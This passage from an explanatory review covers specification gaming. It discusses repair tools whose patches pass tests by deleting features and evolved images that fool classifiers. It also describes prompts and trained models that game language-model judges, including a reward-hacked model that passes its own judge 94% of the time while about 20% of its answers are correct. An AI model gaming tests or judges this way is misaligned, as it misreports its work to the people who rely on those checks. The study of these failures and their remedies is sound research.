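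Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps a longer list. Krakovna started it in 2018 with about 30 cases, merging several collections, including the one by Lehman and colleagues, into a spreadsheet and inviting people to submit more through an online form. The list covers evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, and is meant for clear hacks rather than solutions that are merely poor. By 2020 it had around 60 cases (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). A March 2026 copy of Krakovna's page, in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, still links to the spreadsheet and the form.

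The list makes it harder to dismiss exploits as a few odd accidents, but it can't show how often they occur either, because people submit only the cases that went wrong. It also isn't independent of the earlier collection, since both include Sims's falling towers and Feldt's violent landings.

Both collections also favour exploits that were easy to notice, because nobody has a reason to investigate an exploit that raises the score by a believable amount. Krcah's creatures scored ten times too high, Feldt's controllers were nearly perfect almost immediately, and the programs without their answer files all got perfect scores at once.

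In automated program repair, researchers measured how often patches passed the tests without fixing the defect by rechecking a whole set of results. GenProg's developers had reported in 2012 that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. Qi and colleagues reran the tests on those patches and examined the ones that passed to see whether they removed the defect. For each one that didn't, they wrote a new test that exposed the problem. They did the same for two related tools, RSRepair and AE, and built a fourth, Kali, which can only remove or disable code.

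| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that passed all the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (new tool) | 27 | 3 |

GenProg produced 414 patches for its 55 defects. Only 110 passed all the tests, and only five of those were correct; the other 105 passed because the tests left something out. The remaining 304 patches, about three-quarters of the total, got through because the evaluator was faulty. In the tests for libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error, and did not check the image.

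Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deletions. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, and the patch removed all or part of the feature. One defect in libtiff was a badly written check against numbers too large to store. The patches deleted the check, reopening a security hole that could let an attacker run their own code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to handle ordinary files.

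Lehman and colleagues write that correcting the fitness function, or forbidding certain behaviour, eventually led GenProg to working repairs in the cases they describe. Qi and colleagues tried this on the larger set. They corrected the test scripts, added the new tests and reran GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added tests to catch these, GenProg produced no patches.

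One likely reason is that few correct repairs were available. GenProg builds its patches from code already in the program. Qi and colleagues note that a later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's contained correct patches for only three of those 20. Even in a wider search space, good patches are hard to tell from bad ones. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined sixteen versions of the search spaces of two newer tools. They usually found no more than one correct patch for a defect, and incorrect patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. If there were 500 such incorrect patches for each correct one, a tool that accepted the first patch to pass would almost always accept an incorrect one.

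These figures are better evidence about selecting by tests than about evolution over many generations. RSRepair, which searches at random without breeding anything, did about as badly as GenProg. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a partial repair scored no better than the original, and GenProg had little to guide it. In Sims's experiment, by contrast, each increase in height could add to the score. A population with a smoother fitness signal might therefore find exploits more often than GenProg did, or at least refine them further.

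Smith and colleagues measured the damage on a larger number of smaller programs. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs from a beginners' course, each with two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment, and software generated most of the other from a model solution. GenProg made its repairs using the instructor's tests, and the researchers held out the second set.

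GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it was given for 60% of the programs it tried to repair. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. For programs that had passed most of their tests before repair, a patch was at least as likely to break something as to fix it. The repairs were better when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests. They were much worse when GenProg was given the held-out tests and scored on the instructor's tests instead, which suggests that the quality of the tests matters as well as the number. Trimming unnecessary code from the patches made no difference.

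The students' own corrections had the same weakness, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the students' corrections and GenProg's. After each submission, the students learned only how many tests their program had passed, which is close to what GenProg had to go on, although the students had also read the assignment.

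## How are prompts evolved to train language models?

A language model, like the students and unlike GenProg, can read a description of the task before it writes a new candidate. DéjàQ (Röpke and colleagues) evolves mathematics problems while a model trains on them. R-Zero (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write problems for another and keeps no population. GEPA evolves the instructions for a model whose weights stay fixed.

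| | DéjàQ | R-Zero | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Mathematics problems with answers | Mathematics problems | Instruction prompts |
| Who writes the new ones | The model in training | A second model, the challenger | A model that reads transcripts |
| What scores well | Problems the model solves half the time | Problems on which half the solver's answers agree | Prompts that lead to good answers |
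| What the system keeps | The best problems in each of eight settings | The challenger's weights | Every prompt that beat its parent on a small batch |

All three have predecessors. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder had already evolved instruction prompts, and Evol-Instruct (2023) used a language model to rewrite seed instructions into more complex training examples, as Deng, Wang and Wang note in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026).

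### DéjàQ's archive of problems

DéjàQ stores its problems with MAP-Elites, a method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. The designer divides candidates into kinds and gives each kind a cell in an archive. The program then picks a candidate from the archive, mutates it, works out which cell the offspring belongs in and scores it. The offspring goes into the cell if the cell is empty or if the offspring scores better than the current occupant. Candidates therefore compete only with others of their own kind. The one-sentence prompt in the summarization example at the start would have survived if the archive had included a cell for one-sentence prompts.

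DéjàQ groups word problems by setting: personal life, professional, economic, recreational, events, scientific, technical and environmental. Röpke and colleagues chose these settings after reading through GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school problem templates with changeable numbers, which also supplied the first problems. Their configuration gives each setting four places, which would make 32 problems in all.

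Two processes run at the same time on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One trains the model on problems from the archive, favouring recent ones with high scores. The other picks a high-scoring parent problem and a setting whose problems score poorly, and asks the model to rewrite the parent to fit that setting.

The three versions of the fog-bank problem described earlier came from DéjàQ's three kinds of rewrite. For a setting rewrite, the model is prompted to change the story but keep the mathematical structure and every quantity, so the old answer still holds. When the model moved the fog into a scientific experiment, it also turned the miles into kilometres, which did no harm because all the distances changed in the same way. A distractor rewrite adds one sentence that doesn't affect the answer.

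A symbolic rewrite changes the mathematics, so it needs a new answer. The model has to explain why the old answer is right, choose a change and solve the new problem step by step. Training then treats its solution as correct, and no one else checks it. The fog example is ambiguous. Its answer of 384 minutes is right if the fog's speed falls steadily over time, but if the speed falls steadily with distance, the crossing takes about 399 minutes.

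Distractor and symbolic rewrites can't move a problem to a new setting, so Röpke and colleagues tested them only together with setting rewrites. The full version adds a distractor 40% of the time, a symbolic change 40% of the time, and both 20% of the time.

During development, some smaller models rewrote problems in Spanish or a mix of Spanish and English. The mathematics was still valid, and the score did not penalize the change of language. The published prompts for all three rewrites specify English.

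### Why half right is best

DéjàQ and R-Zero both train with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward, mainly for a correct answer. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from correctness. Rewards for correctness vary most when half the attempts succeed. For a reward of one or zero, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and this is the learnability score.

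Huang and colleagues make a related argument, citing a result that the distance between the current model and the best one that training could reach is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. This is a good reason to think that a half-solved problem leaves room for improvement, but the bound doesn't show how much of that distance the model will cover by training on the problem.

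The program can't observe p directly, so it has the model attempt the problem K times and uses the share of correct answers as an estimate. Putting this share into p(1 − p) gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose p is one half and the model makes two attempts. Half the time it gets exactly one right, which gives 0.25. The other half, it gets both right or both wrong, which gives zero. The average is 0.125, half the true value of 0.25. DéjàQ corrects this by multiplying by K/(K − 1), which is 2 when K is 2.

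DéjàQ uses six attempts per problem in training, so the correction is 6/5. If the model gets two right, the estimate is 6/5 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.27. If it gets three right, the estimate is 0.30. Both are above 0.25, the maximum true learnability, because the correction makes the estimate right on average rather than in each case.

DéjàQ does its scoring on the server that already runs the model's attempts during training. That server was busy only 3% of the time when training used a fixed set of problems, and about half the time when DéjàQ used all three kinds of rewrite. Röpke and colleagues still found that runs with rewriting were slower, probably because training and evolution sometimes had to wait for each other.

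### Keeping the archive healthy

Röpke and colleagues list several pitfalls of evolving problems this way, with a precaution against each. A few successful parents can crowd out the rest and pass on their errors. DéjàQ therefore counts how many times each problem has been rewritten and chooses heavily rewritten ones less often as parents. Errors could still build up over a long run, so the program periodically replaces the problems in a small share of the cells with clean ones from the starting set.

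The archive could also fill with trivial paraphrases, so each rewrite must differ enough from its parent according to BLEU, which compares texts by the word sequences they share. BLEU measures only wording, so a rewrite that puts the fog bank in a laboratory can pass even though the arithmetic is unchanged.

The last precaution is against outdated scores. As the model improves, a problem it used to solve half the time may become easy, but its old score would keep it in the archive. DéjàQ reduces stored scores by 5% at a time, so a score of 0.30 falls to about 0.18 after ten reductions. When the problem comes up in training, DéjàQ updates its score using the new attempts.

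### Did the evolved problems help?

Röpke and colleagues compared two versions of DéjàQ with the untrained model and two simpler training methods. "Random templates" trained the model on problems drawn evenly from the starting set. "Archive without rewriting" kept DéjàQ's archive and learnability scores, but took every new candidate from the starting set. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

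| Training | Symbolic | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | MATH-500 | Unusual problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 77.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 | 86.6 |
| Random templates | 85.4 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 | 81.6 |
| Archive without rewriting | 87.6 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 63.2 | 79.6 |
| DéjàQ, setting rewrites only | 94.1 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 |
| DéjàQ, all three rewrites | 94.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 89.0 |

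The first three tests use problems like those in training, with up to two extra clauses to make them harder. MATH-500 contains more advanced mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the unusual problems, which have settings such as dreams and fantasy worlds.

Training with either of the simpler methods made the model worse. On problems with two extra clauses, training with the archive but without rewriting lowered its score by 16 points. Röpke and colleagues suggest that the model's developers had already trained it on carefully chosen data, and that more training on basic problems undid some of the benefit.

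DéjàQ's gains on the first two tests are large, around six or seven points, even though a sizeable share of the evolved problems were invalid. The gains elsewhere are less certain. On MATH-500, the full version beat the untrained model by 1.6 points, but each score has a margin of error of about four points either way. These margins match what the number of test questions alone would produce, so they leave out differences between training runs.

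The version with an archive but no rewriting shows that selecting for learnability was not enough without new problems to select from. But no version rewrote problems and kept them at random, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from selection, and rewriting alone might have produced much of it.

### R-Zero's trained challenger

R-Zero starts without any problems or answers. Huang and colleagues make two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver, and alternate between training them. While the challenger trains, the solver's weights stay fixed, and the solver answers each new question ten times. The most common answer counts as the correct one.

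The challenger's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) define the reward as min(s, 1 − s), the smaller of the agreeing and disagreeing shares. The reward is 0.3 if seven of ten answers agree, and it peaks at 0.5 when half agree. Huang and colleagues' formula gives exactly twice this amount, so it ranks questions in the same order.

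This resembles learnability, but it measures agreement rather than correctness. Suppose the solver answers 12 six times and 15 four times, and the correct answer is 15. If DéjàQ had the correct answer stored, it would record a p of 0.4. R-Zero has no stored answer, so it would record an s of 0.6, the share of answers that match the majority. The question earns a high score either way, but R-Zero would then label it with the majority answer and train the solver to say 12.

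R-Zero penalizes repetition to stop the challenger from writing one good question over and over. It groups the questions in a batch by BLEU similarity and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the score of every question in that group. In a batch of 128 questions, each question in a group of 32 would lose 0.25, while a question unlike any other would lose less than 0.01. If seven of ten answers agreed, a question in the large group would drop from 0.6 to 0.35 on Huang and colleagues' scale. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the challenger can repeat a question from an earlier batch without losing points.

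After five training steps, the challenger writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps each question on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and trains the solver to match the most common answer. The filter removes questions that are too easy or too hard. It should also remove some that make no sense, since these often produce answers with little agreement.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by 6.5 points, but performance fell with further rounds. Questions from an untrained challenger raised the average by only about 2.4 points. Without the repetition penalty, R-Zero's gain shrank to about 3.2 points, so most of the benefit of training the challenger depended on keeping its questions varied.

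Other systems reward the challenger differently. *SPICE* (2025) compared four rewards, including R-Zero's and that of another system, Absolute Zero, which rewards the challenger more the more often the solver fails. SPICE's own reward, which uses the whole spread of answers, gave the best results. R-Zero's reward is the same whether ten answers split into two groups of five or into one group of five and five stray answers.

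### Is a challenger like a population?

R-Zero discards its questions after each round, so no question has offspring. The loop still has variation, scoring and selection. Random sampling from the challenger produces new questions, the solver's answers determine their scores, and training makes the challenger more likely to write questions like the high scorers. This tendency is stored in the challenger's weights, rather than in a population of successful questions.

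Deng and colleagues give a more exact version of this comparison. Suppose training rewards the challenger but also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Then the ideal challenger writes question x with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the probability that the original model writes the question, r(x) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, a question with a reward of 0.8 becomes about seven times as common relative to one with a reward of 0.4. Nothing in this formula requires a trained challenger. Any method that picks questions in these proportions would do, including a population.

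Deng and colleagues built such a method, called DEO. A model with fixed weights writes 2,000 questions and then proposes rewrites of them, and the solver scores each rewrite. A higher-scoring rewrite always replaces its parent, and a lower-scoring one sometimes does. With β at 0.2, a rewrite that scores 0.2 lower would replace its parent about 37% of the time. This rule only approximates the ideal proportions, because it doesn't correct for how likely the model is to propose each rewrite.

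DEO reached accuracy close to R-Zero's in 52% to 61% less time on three models. R-Zero used larger pools of questions on two of these models, which may explain part of the difference, but DEO also took 57% less time on the third. Deng and colleagues replaced R-Zero's challenger with an evolving pool of questions and got similar results, which is the best evidence that R-Zero belongs in the comparison.

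DEO also labels its questions with majority answers. Deng and colleagues showed that, in an idealised version of DEO, a single answer from the trained model becomes nearly as accurate as a majority vote of the original model's answers. Their guarantee doesn't cover learning answers that the original model couldn't produce. R-Zero uses the same kind of label, so it may well have a similar limit.

### GEPA's many winners

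GEPA divides its example tasks into a set for rewriting prompts and a set for choosing between them. Its pool starts with a single prompt, or one group of prompts if the system uses several. In each round, GEPA runs a parent from the pool on a small batch from the first set. A language model then reads the transcripts and feedback and rewrites one prompt. If the new version beats its parent on that batch, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every task in the second set.

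The choice of parent depends on which prompts scored best on each task in the second set, rather than on average scores. In this invented example, the pool has four prompts and the second set has four tasks.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 1 in 4 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1 in 2 |
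| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 37.5 | 1 in 4 |
| D | 75 | 75 | 75 | 35 | 65 | 0 |

B leads on two tasks, so it is twice as likely to become the parent as A or C. C does badly on most tasks, but it may contain the one instruction that task 4 needs. D has the second-highest average but cannot become the parent, because A beats it on every task. GEPA also won't choose a prompt that ties for best on some task if another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that this affects only the choice of parent, and no prompt leaves the pool. When the search ends, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average, which here would be A.

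Agrawal and colleagues took this idea from MAP-Elites and replaced its cells with tasks. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance what kinds of prompt there are. In their tests, it also worked better than always breeding from the prompt with the best average.

The main result compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. The average score over six tasks was 45.2 with the original prompts, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA, so the reported gain of 6% over GRPO is in percentage points. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs per task, while GEPA's budget averaged about 3,900. The 35-fold saving in runs comes from the most favourable task, on which GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GRPO did better on one task, the AIME-2025 competition problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%, a difference of about two of the test's 30 problems.

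The benefit depends on the task and the model. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer models, starting from one-line prompts. Accuracy on held-out MATH-500 problems rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek improved mainly by giving complete answers in a form the scoring program could read, whereas Qwen got more of the mathematics right.

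Neither model improved on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents. For Qwen, GEPA returned the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues had seen their largest gain on Qwen3 8B, 20 points, on HotpotQA, but their system had to write its own search queries. Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs that included the two the model needed, which probably left less for a better prompt to improve.

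Agrawal and colleagues ran the same loop with the score reversed, to search for instructions that lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 without contradicting the task. The evolved prompt told the model, among other things, that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

GEPA doesn't change the model's weights, but Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) made it part of training in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. Every six training steps, they ran GEPA on the current model, starting from the previous prompts, and kept four or eight of the new ones. The model then attempted each problem with each of these prompts, and reinforcement learning compared the attempts and updated the weights. Keeping several prompts made the attempts more varied, which gave the model more differences to learn from.

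Tiwari and colleagues tested this on predicting the output of code, on mathematics and on checking facts against several documents. It matched the best result of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third as many training steps on the code and fact-checking tasks, and in about 70% as many on mathematics. These figures don't include the computation used to search for prompts. The prompts and the model also adapt to each other, since each new set of prompts evolves on the latest weights and then shapes the next update.

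## What happens when a learned model does the judging?

DéjàQ can check the answer to a mathematics problem against a stored one. Pictures and most kinds of writing have no single right answer, and people tire of rating them, so researchers have long tried to train models to rate them instead.

### Learning one person's taste

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, set out to learn a user's preferences from sessions of interactive evolution and then evolve similar images without the user. They compared five neural network designs. Norton, Heath and Ventura, in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, explain that the images the user had picked served as positive examples and that every pixel was an input. This meant there were many inputs and few examples. A user who picks three images in each of twenty generations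 provides sixty positive examples, while an image of 50 by 50 pixels has 2,500 inputs.

The networks could learn the images they trained on but did badly on new ones. *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, by Machado, Romero and Manaris, reports that the best design had an error of 0.20 on images it had not seen, compared with 0.24 for random scores with the same spread as the training scores. The network had therefore picked up very little of the user's taste.

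Machado and colleagues add that even an accurate network would have had a drawback. All its training images came from the user's past sessions, so it would probably steer evolution back to similar ones. Baluja and colleagues wanted similar images, but favoring them makes evolution unlikely to find a new kind of picture that the user would like.

### Retraining the critic on evolved images

Machado and colleagues trained their own network, the critic, to tell paintings from computer-made images. They used 3,322 works by artists such as Cézanne, Picasso and van Gogh, and 3,500 random pictures from a program that, like Sims's, draws each picture from an equation. The critic received 41 measurements of each picture, such as its average colour and how hard it was to compress, instead of the pixels. It misclassified fewer than 1% of the images held back from its training.

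Evolution then used the critic's output, a score from 0 to 10, as its fitness signal. Any image scoring above 4.9 counted as a painting. The best image passed that mark by the fourth generation and scored over 9 by the tenth. The random pictures had mostly been either very simple or very noisy, and paintings fall in between. The winning images were of medium complexity, so the critic had apparently learned to rely on this difference.

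The researchers added all 2,500 images from the run to the computer-made set, retrained the critic and started again from the same initial population. They completed eleven runs this way, and in every one evolution found images that the critic classed as paintings, usually with scores above 9. Retraining sometimes delayed this. In one run the best score was still 1.43 at generation 20 but reached 9.93 by generation 30.

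Machado and colleagues explain the problem with an invented example that has two measurements, x and y. Suppose the paintings cluster around (4, 3) and the computer-made images around (6, 4). A critic can separate them by accepting everything with an x of 5.5 or less. But this rule also accepts an image at (0, 10), which is about eight units from the paintings, while the computer-made images it rejects are only about two units away. No training image was near (0, 10), so training did not correct the rule there. If evolution produces images with an x of about 1, retraining may narrow the accepted range of x to between 2.5 and 5.5, but the critic would still accept any value of y.

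A learned judge can be accurate on nearly every image like those in its training data and still be a poor guide for evolution. Selection favours whatever scores highest, and the highest-scoring images may be unlike any the judge was trained on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the same pattern when language models train on a learned score. Early in training, high scores go with real quality, but once the outputs move beyond the data the score was learned from, superficial features dominate the score. The survey calls the resulting difference between score and quality the proxy gap.

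Retraining also had a drawback. Machado and colleagues tested the first and eleventh critics on three new sets of images. The table shows the percentage of each set that each critic classed as paintings.

| Images | First critic | Eleventh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Masterpieces by other artists | 99.7 | 96.9 |
| Paintings found through Google | 96.4 | 90.9 |
| Favourites that people had evolved by hand | 18.0 | 10.1 |

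The eleventh critic was better at recognising computer-made images, but it rejected about 9% of the paintings from Google, up from less than 4%. *Breaking the Mould*, by Correia, Machado and colleagues, describes a later version of the system that removes from the training set any painting the critic misclassifies as an evolved image. This makes the critic's task easier, partly by narrowing what counts as a painting. The goal of both projects was for the program to keep changing its style, so it suited them to have the critic and population adapt to each other endlessly. This would be less useful to someone who simply wanted good pictures.

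### Peaks that aren't there

Engineers ran into the same problem when they replaced an accurate simulator with a faster model. Jin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* gives the example of simulating airflow around a design, which could take more than ten hours per candidate. Engineers can instead simulate a few designs, fit a model to the results and let evolution use the model's predictions.

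With few samples and many design variables, such a model will be wrong somewhere. Jin warns that evolution is very likely to converge on a false optimum if it uses only the model. A false optimum is a design that is best according to the model but not according to the real fitness function. Averaging repeated scores from the model doesn't help, because the model makes the same error each time.

Suppose a judge model is trained on readers' ratings of summaries between 50 and 150 words long, and the readers preferred the longer ones. The model may then give its highest score to a 1,000-word summary, although no reader has rated one that long. A single reader's rating of that summary would expose the error, and adding it to the training data would help correct the model.

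The standard remedy is evolution control, which re-scores some candidates with the true function and adds the new scores to the model's training data. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) introduced two forms of it after finding that evolution converged incorrectly on two standard test problems when the model had false optima. Individual-based control re-scores some candidates in a generation, either the ones the model rates highest or a random selection. Generation-based control re-scores every candidate in certain generations.

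How often to re-score depends on how accurate the model is, which changes as the population moves. Jin notes that a fixed schedule can make the search swing back and forth when the model's errors are large, so some systems re-score more often when the model has been inaccurate.

Machado's retraining added every evolved image to the training data as a counterexample, however good it was, whereas evolution control finds out the true score first. Finding the true score of a picture would mean asking a person again. The systems that Jin cites as stand-ins for tired human raters never did this, presumably because they were meant to spare the rater.

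### Images that fooled classifiers

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used much stronger image classifiers as judges. One network recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and another recognised 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They evolved images with MAP-Elites, giving each digit or object its own cell. An image's score was the network's confidence, the probability it assigned to the cell's label.

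The experiment used two encodings for the images. In the direct encoding, each pixel had its own genes and could change independently, which produced images like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns. With a digit classifier, both encodings produced images that no person would recognise but that the classifier labelled as digits with more than 99% confidence.

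Photographs were harder. With the direct encoding, the median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 kinds of object passed 99%. Patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, and many passed 99%. Some contained a fragment of the real object, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Stitching is enough to tell a baseball from the other 999 kinds of object, so the classifier could identify a baseball with little evidence of a ball.

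Many of these images also fooled a second network with different random starting weights or a different design, while others fooled only the network that had scored them. The shared errors must have come from something the networks had in common, such as their training data, so a second judge that shared it could not be relied on to catch them.

The researchers then retrained each classifier with an extra label for fooling images. This barely helped the digit classifier, and evolution still produced new images that scored 99.99% after fifteen rounds of retraining. For the photograph classifier, median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88% to 12%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a network can learn to tell patterns from photographs more easily than from digits, which are simple shapes. Retraining may therefore work when the exploits share a recognisable feature that good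 candidates lack.

### Prompts that please the judge

A language-model judge has trained on so much text that it is hard to say which outputs are unfamiliar to it. But a search can exploit any consistent preferences the judge has about ordinary text.

The prompt described earlier, which raised a judge's pass rate without improving the work, told the system to begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of terms the judge favoured (Wahi, 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*). Nothing in the earlier mutations had pointed to those terms, and the search found them because they raised the score.

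The judges in Wahi's systems also had a systematic bias towards tidy-looking code. One program never released the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. A human expert gave it one out of five for robustness, but the judge gave it four and praised its conventional names.

A similar problem appears when one model writes adversarial prompts and another learns to defend against them. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the first model only on a judge's verdict can raise its reward while its prompts lose the meaning of the original request. The system therefore gives no reward to a prompt that has moved too far from the request. The defending model can also take a shortcut by refusing everything, so its training includes harmless questions that it must answer. *Language Self-Play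 For Data-Free Training* (2025) penalizes moving too far from the original model, partly to stop its challenger from writing meaningless prompts.

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, measured how much of a prompt's gain depends on its judge. They tuned prompts for answering Swiss law examination questions using either a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, or a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Each search lasted six rounds and kept only the best prompt. Both judges then scored the tuned prompts' answers to 2,541 other questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

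| Model answering | Tuned to lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient, scored by strict | Tuned to strict, scored by strict | Tuned to strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every prompt also improved scores from the judge that wasn't used to tune it. For three of the four models, the strict judge gave higher scores to the prompts tuned to the lenient judge than to those tuned to the strict one. If the searches had mainly found tricks that worked on one judge, the prompts tuned to the strict judge should have done best with that judge.

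The strict judge did produce some over-fitting. One of its prompts contained a rule about which articles of the criminal code to avoid in a defamation case, which is little help with most law questions. Elganayni and colleagues suggest that strict feedback produced narrow prohibitions, while lenient feedback produced general advice on structuring an answer.

They also read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found that the legal analysis had improved. This was a small check on the most favourable cases. The improved answers were all longer than the originals, and both judges may have favoured length.

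### Would more judges help?

A judge from another company or model family might not share the weakness that a prompt exploits. Two studies of prompt optimisation tested this by re-scoring prompts with different judges. One of them, *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), compared ten prompts from its own method with ten from a rival method, and its prompts kept their lead under judges from other families. This supports the ranking of the two methods, but both sets of prompts could have benefited from a weakness that all the judges shared.

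*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) compared an optimised prompt with the one it started from on twelve held-out tasks. A judge from the same model family as the one used in tuning measured a gain of 0.069, and a second judge, from another family, measured 0.129. One of the researchers also labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The second judge agreed with these labels on 91% of relevance decisions and 80% of factual support decisions, at least as often as the first judge did. When the two judges disagreed, the first was more lenient. With so few tasks and one annotator, this is only a spot check, but it suggests that the gain was real.

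*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from training a model's weights instead of evolving a prompt. The model answered school mathematics problems without showing its working, judged its own answers and was trained to produce more of the answers it had passed. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

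Zhou then gave the wrong answers to other judges. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original judge (Qwen, 4 billion weights) | 65 | 91 |
| A larger Qwen model (14 billion weights) | 57 | 77 |
| Llama | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44 | 55 |

The answers had also become more convincing to judges that weren't used in training, much as some of the fooling images worked on other classifiers. Requiring three judges to agree removed some of the errors, but fewer than if their mistakes had been independent, because an answer that fooled one judge was more likely to fool the others. Training against the whole panel didn't solve the problem either.

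These results may differ partly because the room for error differed. A judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers. With 20% of answers correct, the excess can be as much as 80 points, and Zhou observed 74. When the model showed its working, it started with about 84% correct, and the excess after training was only nine points. Training weights also gives a model more ways to adapt to a judge than six rounds of prompt changes do.

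A panel can also fail in the other direction, by giving the search too little guidance. Elganayni and colleagues tuned one model's prompt to raise the lowest score from a panel of judges. The panel's score rose by less than one point, and with the strict judge alone the prompt did slightly worse than the original. The judges penalised opposite faults, so their combined feedback did little to show the search what to change.

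### Changing how the judge decides

Wahi tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its instructions. Over four rounds of changes, such as tighter definitions and caps on the score for known defects, exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. In the next round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

There were only 54 sets of code, so these percentages are 25, 23 and 28 matches. Each figure comes from a single run, and a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores. Whether the judge gives its reasons before or after the score may well matter, but a difference of three to five matches is weak evidence. The instructions that reached 51.9% on all 54 sets had reached 80% on the 15 used to tune them, which shows that a judge's instructions can easily over-fit too.

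Zhou tested a more demanding change and got a much clearer result. When the judge saw a proposed answer and was told to solve the problem again, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that has solved the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. Using this judge as the reward during training also prevented the convincing errors from building up.

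This works when the judge can solve the problem and there is one answer to compare. It would be harder to apply to a summary, because two good summaries can differ in nearly every sentence.

Another option is to fit the judge to true scores before the search begins. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) did this for programs that control a shopping agent. They evolved the code of a judge until its scores matched the real rewards on clothing purchases, then froze it and used it to evolve programs that bought other products. The search did not use the real rewards for those products. The real reward rose from about 0.31 for the simple starting program to an average of 0.78 over five runs. A judge with fixed criteria led to 0.70, and having the model that wrote the programs also score them led to 0.61. The three judges ranked in the same order on shopping tasks not used in the search.

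The fixed-criteria judge's scores were off by 0.22 on average, but the program it chose was typically within 0.01 of the best available. Most of its errors evidently didn't change which program came first. The fitted judge's task was also easier than that of many judges of prompts, because the same rules for scoring a purchase applied to clothing and everything else.

### Where a person's time is best spent

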